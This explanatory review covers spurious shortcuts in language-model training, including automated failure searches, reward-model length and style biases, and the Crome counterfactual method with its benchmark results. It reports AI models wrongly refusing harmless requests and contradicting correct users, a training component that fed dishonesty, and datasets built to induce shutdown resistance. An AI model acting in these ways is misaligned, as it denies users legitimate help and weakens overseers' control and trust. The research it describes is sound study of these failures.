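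Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features taken from Tülu 3's training prompts. The tested model answers them, and another language model scores how badly each answer fails. The next round uses the features of the highest-scoring prompts more often. A typical search has 15 parallel runs with 360 prompts in each round.

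The table shows the percentage of each search's 75 final outputs that were failures. "Analysis" means concentrating on a problem while ignoring something more important, such as the user's distress. The other columns cover refusing a harmless request, contradicting a user who is right, needless code and needless mathematics.

| Model | Refusal | Contradiction | Analysis | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
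| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the search keeps only the highest-scoring prompts. Fifteen runs of ten rounds produce 54,000 prompts. A model that failed on one prompt in 500 would fail on about 108 of them, which is more than enough to fill all 75 places and give a score of 100 per cent, even if the search did not improve from one round to the next. A score of zero does not guarantee that a model is safe, because the search may have missed the features that cause that model to fail.

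The table is also a poor guide to the effect of model size. Contradictions become rarer from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, which is usually the order of Claude models from smallest to largest. But Sonnet had far more failures in the analysis column than Haiku, and Opus had slightly more in the code column. The three models may differ in post-training data as well as in parameter count, which Anthropic does not publish.

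The failures recurred when the researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Apart from the low-scoring mathematics search, average failure rates were generally in the tens of per cent, only slightly below those for the original wording. The prompts had been selected for causing failures, so these rates don't show how often users would encounter such failures.

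*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about sacrificing one passenger on a lifeboat. Across many sampled answers for each pattern, the frequency of the behaviour ranged from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The causes are unknown.

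### Small sums and added context

Small changes in wording can determine whether Claude Haiku makes an arithmetic error. Murray and colleagues asked it whether 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Can 2+5=7?". They found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error. The more capable Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake on a more irregular set of sums.

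As with Tülu 3 and inventions, Claude has the relevant knowledge, but the wording of a prompt can still lead it to a wrong answer. Outsiders can't check whether a similar set of rejections is the cause without access to Claude's training data. Training on true and false sums with the same wording would be an obvious remedy to try.

The text around a question also affects how often models fail. The tests above gave each model a single prompt with no other instructions. When the researchers added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which describe how Claude should behave, failures became much rarer but did not stop. With Tülu 3, putting almost any earlier exchange before the question reduced wrongful rejections of true inventions. Even examples of the model rejecting false claims helped, though examples of it accepting true ones helped more. Part of the improvement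 therefore came from making the prompt look less like the short training questions, regardless of what the added text said.

### When nobody knows what to balance

Some later cases have been harder to correct with added examples. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the faulty reward. Balancing the supervised data alone would not have removed the habit, because it came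 from a reward rather than from example answers.

Anthropic dealt with a more serious problem by leaving data out. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the company trained Claude Opus 4.7 with a component on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, then omitted that component from Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Omission is the simpler remedy when nobody can say which feature of the data caused the harm, but the next model also loses anything useful the data taught.

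People often can't foresee such effects by reading the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to create 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Each has about 150 examples. The search fine-tuned a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets had the same effect on models of other sizes and from other developers.

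Machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect in 63 per cent of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent, although larger models weren't reliably better. The search had favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so ordinary datasets should be easier to judge. But the result suggests that reading a dataset will not always reveal which examples need balancing.

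CAD editors need a correct answer that a small edit can reverse, but they don't have to identify the shortcut. An exercise in business skills may not have such an answer, unlike a question about who invented the airplane.

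## Counterfactual answer pairs for reward models

A request for career advice has no correct label for an editor to reverse, but an edit can still make an answer better or worse. Edits of that kind can help to train a reward model, which developers use in post-training to judge answers. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In the standard Bradley-Terry design, it gives each answer A to a question Q a score s(Q, A), and the probability that it prefers A₁ to A₂ is

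P(A₁ beats A₂) = σ(s(Q, A₁) − s(Q, A₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A pairwise reward model instead reads both answers together and names the better one.

Developers then train an assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, or have the assistant write several answers and keep the best-scoring one. Either way, the reward model's shortcuts affect the assistant's answers.

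### Length, format and tone

If the preferred answers in the training pairs tend to be longer, a reward model can use length as a shortcut. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for one survey question about customer experience. The preferred answer is a single question, and the rejected answer is a 14-question form that opens with "Sure!" and ends by thanking the reader. A reward model that favours length, numbered lists and politeness would choose the form.

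*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that such patterns are common in preference data. Annotators tend to reward answers that agree with their beliefs, and training an assistant on their preferences can turn a slight bias towards longer answers into a large one.

Like "not" in NLI, though, length is sometimes relevant, so a model can neither ignore it nor rely on it alone. In work that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on questions where annotators wanted a longer answer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) also found that few methods weakened the link between length and reward while keeping accuracy high.

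One remedy is to add a known bias to the worse answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrote rejected answers to add more of an unwanted feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and fine-tuned reward models to keep preferring the good answer. This reduced all five biases it targeted, but someone had to identify each one first. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting a single bias can shift the assistant's training towards another.

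### One question through Crome

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, edits the features that should matter, so nobody has to list the ones that shouldn't. Their worked example starts with the question "Can you provide a table showing two potential causes for global warming?" Both answers are tables that list greenhouse gases and changes in land use. The preferred one explains how each cause warms the planet, while the rejected one leaves out most of the explanation and refers to a table that isn't there. Crome processes them in three steps:

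1. **Attributes.** A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the question and both answers and lists five attributes that should determine quality. Here they are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. For each one, it also describes what would raise or lower it.
2. **Causal pairs.** Gemini rewrites the preferred answer to make one attribute worse at a time, and the rejected answer to make one attribute better at a time. In the less accurate version, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". In the badly formatted version, the text is no longer in a table. The reward model learns to prefer the better member of each pair, made up of an original and its rewrite.
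3. **Neutral pairs.** Crome takes two answers to the same question and attaches them to an unrelated one. If the two global-warming tables followed a question about serial ports, neither would help the user, so the pair would be labelled a tie. In the paper's own example, two answers about a Renaissance comedy follow a question about the RS232 and RS485 standards.

For a tie, the training loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when Δ is zero, so any preference based on length or style increases it.

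As with other machine-written counterfactuals, a filter removes some of the pairs. A reward model trained only on the original data predicts the probability that one answer is better than the other, and Crome keeps a pair if that prediction is more than 0.2 from the target. It therefore keeps a causal pair if the model gives the better answer less than an 80 per cent chance, and a tie if the model gives either answer more than 70 per cent. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs.

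The example also shows that the edits are imperfect. A separate check rejected the more concise version of the weaker answer, which had lost the table's header row. But it passed a less clear version that no longer explained how the gases trap heat, even though that omission also made the answer less complete.

### Results with three base models

Srivastava and colleagues built reward models from Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model trained on UltraFeedback and with RRM, a 2024 method that adds answers taken from other questions but doesn't edit individual attributes.

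The main test, RewardBench, covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A second test, reWordBench, changes the wording or form of the same items without changing which answer is better. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in per cent. The last column gives Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench in points, taken from the expanded version of the paper (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

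| Base model and design | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | Lead on reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 5.2 |

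Crome did best in every row, and its advantage doesn't shrink consistently with size. Between the two Gemma models, the only ones from the same family, Crome's gain over the ordinary reward model in the pairwise design fell from 16.9 points at 2 billion parameters to 6.6 at 9 billion. But the smaller ordinary model was barely better than guessing, so it had far more errors to correct, and Crome removed about the same share of errors at both sizes (37 and 35 per cent). In the Bradley-Terry design, that share rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

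Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the results for Gemma 2B and Qwen come from single training runs. The experiments also stop at 9 billion parameters, so they can't show what would happen with a much larger base model.

As with CAD, the benefit appears on data from sources other than the training set. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the 9-billion-parameter pairwise model scored 74.0 per cent with Crome and 74.6 per cent with ordinary training. On RewardBench, most of Crome's lead over RRM came from the safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points) categories.

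Crome's 9.1-point lead on reWordBench is also uneven. The median lead across the 23 kinds of change was 5.6 points, but the lead exceeded 50 points for two jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model accept harmful answers. Crome led by 7.5 points on a change that adds remarks such as "and false is not true", similar to those that lowered RoBERTa's accuracy after CAD. It fell 31 points behind RRM when correct code was followed by an incorrect solution that Python would never run.

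Crome reduced the preference for long answers. On 761 RewardBench items where the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, it scored 83.2 per cent, compared with 67.7 for RRM and 63.5 for the ordinary reward model. Some of this gain may come from safety questions, where the correct answer is often a brief refusal.

Crome's lead was smaller on RewardBench 2, a newer test, where Srivastava and colleagues report 63.6 per cent for Crome, 62.0 for RRM and 58.0 for the ordinary model. Crome beat RRM by more than 9 points on both factuality and safety but trailed it by 5.6 on following precise instructions and 4.4 on mathematics.

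Assistants also improved somewhat. Gemma 2 9B was trained with DPO on preferences from each reward model, then tested on general instructions with AlpacaEval 2.0. After correction for answer length, its win rate was 59.9 per cent with Crome and 56.2 per cent with RRM. Without the correction, RRM was slightly ahead, at 79.6 per cent against 78.5.

### What the neutral pairs add

To separate the effects of causal and neutral pairs, Srivastava and colleagues trained versions of the 9-billion-parameter pairwise model with different mixtures. They tried ties under irrelevant questions, ties between an answer and its paraphrase, and aligned rewrites, which give the worse answer the content of the better one in the worse answer's original style. The table shows each version's lead over RRM in points.

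| Training pairs added | RewardBench | Harder chat only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal only | 3.5 | −7.0 | 9.2 |
| Causal, irrelevant questions | 5.4 | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| Causal, paraphrases | 3.3 | −7.6 | 9.9 |
| Causal, aligned rewrites | 3.4 | −5.3 | 12.5 |
| Causal, irrelevant questions and aligned rewrites | 4.6 | −1.1 | 11.3 |

Causal pairs account for most of the improvement. Srivastava and colleagues write that every kind of neutral pair did better than causal pairs alone, but only the mixture in the last row did better on both tests. The irrelevant questions used in the main version of Crome improved accuracy almost entirely on harder chat, and they slightly lowered it on reWordBench, the test of robustness to irrelevant changes.

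This may be because a reward model can learn to rate two answers as tied whenever neither fits the question, yet could still favour the longer of two relevant answers. The shortcut of checking relevance doesn't work on aligned rewrites, because both answers address the question and differ mainly in style.

The paper's theory doesn't explain what neutral pairs contribute. It considers k quality attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m edited pairs, and finds that the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to

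4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m).

The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so even a large number of them would do little harm. But the proof assumes that edits never change a spurious attribute. In practice, making an answer clearer can also make it longer, and the neutral pairs are meant to deal with such side effects.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies which ties, or pairs of equally good answers, are worth adding. Training on a tie corrects the model's preference m for one of the two answers, and the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2). The model therefore learns nothing from a tie between answers it already rates equally, which is also a good reason for Crome's filter.

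They tested this with DPO on Llama 3.2 1B. The model recommends one of two hotels, and in the training data, irrelevant details such as the building's age predict which hotel is better. On test data with this pattern reversed, accuracy was 92.1 per cent after adding the 500 ties with the largest m and 74.6 per cent after adding 500 random ties. Unlike Crome, this method required the researchers to know which details were irrelevant.

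### More ordinary data and better ordinary data

Crome's training set is larger than UltraFeedback, but extra data alone doesn't explain its results. Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM up to 50 per cent more preference data to match the cost of Crome's edits:

| Training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| RRM, about 230,000 examples | 82.5 | 63.9 |
| RRM, 25% more | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| RRM, 50% more | 82.6 | 64.5 |
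| Crome, about 230,000 examples | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| Crome, a third fewer | 86.0 | 73.7 |

This comparison is nearly size-matched, and it favours counterfactuals. It doesn't purely test them against ordinary data, though, because RRM's examples include its own artificial pairs. As with DISCO, the edits may also transfer knowledge from the model that wrote them, so a fairer control would spend the same money on having Gemini choose between unedited answers.

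*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why more of the same data may not help. In its analysis of DPO, as in Joshi and He's linear model, a spurious feature gains weight from its correlation with the preferred answer or with the robust features. Both correlations come from the data source, so collecting more pairs from it doesn't remove them. The analysis treats the model's features as fixed, so it doesn't show whether a larger model with better features would have the same problem.

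Better preference data reduced the benefit of Crome more clearly than a larger base model did. Srivastava and colleagues repeated their comparison with 20,000 questions from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset. The ordinary reward model then scored 76.4 per cent on reWordBench, more than the 73.1 that Crome had reached with UltraFeedback. Crome scored 81.6 with Skywork, but led RRM by only 1.9 points. On RewardBench, that lead fell from 5.3 points to 1.8.

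### Letting a language model define quality

Gemini selects which attributes to treat as important and writes the edits used to teach them. If it treated a confident tone as accuracy, the causal pairs would train the reward model to favour confidence. The preferences in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so human judgement may not correct the mistake.

The choice of attributes matters. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini's list with five usually spurious features, including emoji and length, accuracy on RewardBench fell significantly. This shows that Gemini's attributes are better than deliberately bad ones, but not that they are the right ones.

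Srivastava and colleagues also argue that Crome does more than copy Gemini, because its reward model scored 87.9 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 85.0 for Gemini. When Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits, the reward model scored 85.2 and Gemma 83.0. However, the reward models had also trained on UltraFeedback, while the larger models received only a plain prompt. On safety, where Crome gained the most over RRM, it scored about the same as Gemini (87.0 against 86.3), as one would expect if it had mainly learned Gemini's standards.

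Gemini and Gemma chose similar attributes. Across 50 questions, other language models judged that 70 to 74 per cent of the attributes on the two lists matched. This agreement may mean the attributes are sound, but both models come from Google and could make the same mistakes about quality.

A discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes the limit of such methods when developers can't observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after careful inspection. Training on ties chosen by that standard can stop a model from relying on what looks good at a glance, but it can't correct errors that careful inspection also misses. In Crome, Gemini's judgement similarly limits what a reward model can learn from the edits, although the original preferences may add something.

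One alternative is to collect reasons along with preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang (2026) trains a reward model to base each preference on a stated reason, and reports up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the data source changes. If people supply the reasons, there is no need for a language model to infer why they preferred an answer.

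Other reward models write a critique before they choose. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes between training that checks only the final choice and training that also checks the critique. If training checks only the choice, a model can earn full reward for a correct choice even if its critique gives a bad reason, so a shortcut that usually leads to the right choice can survive. Srivastava and colleagues did not train reward models that write critiques, so their results can't show whether reasoning before scoring would make Crome's edits unnecessary.
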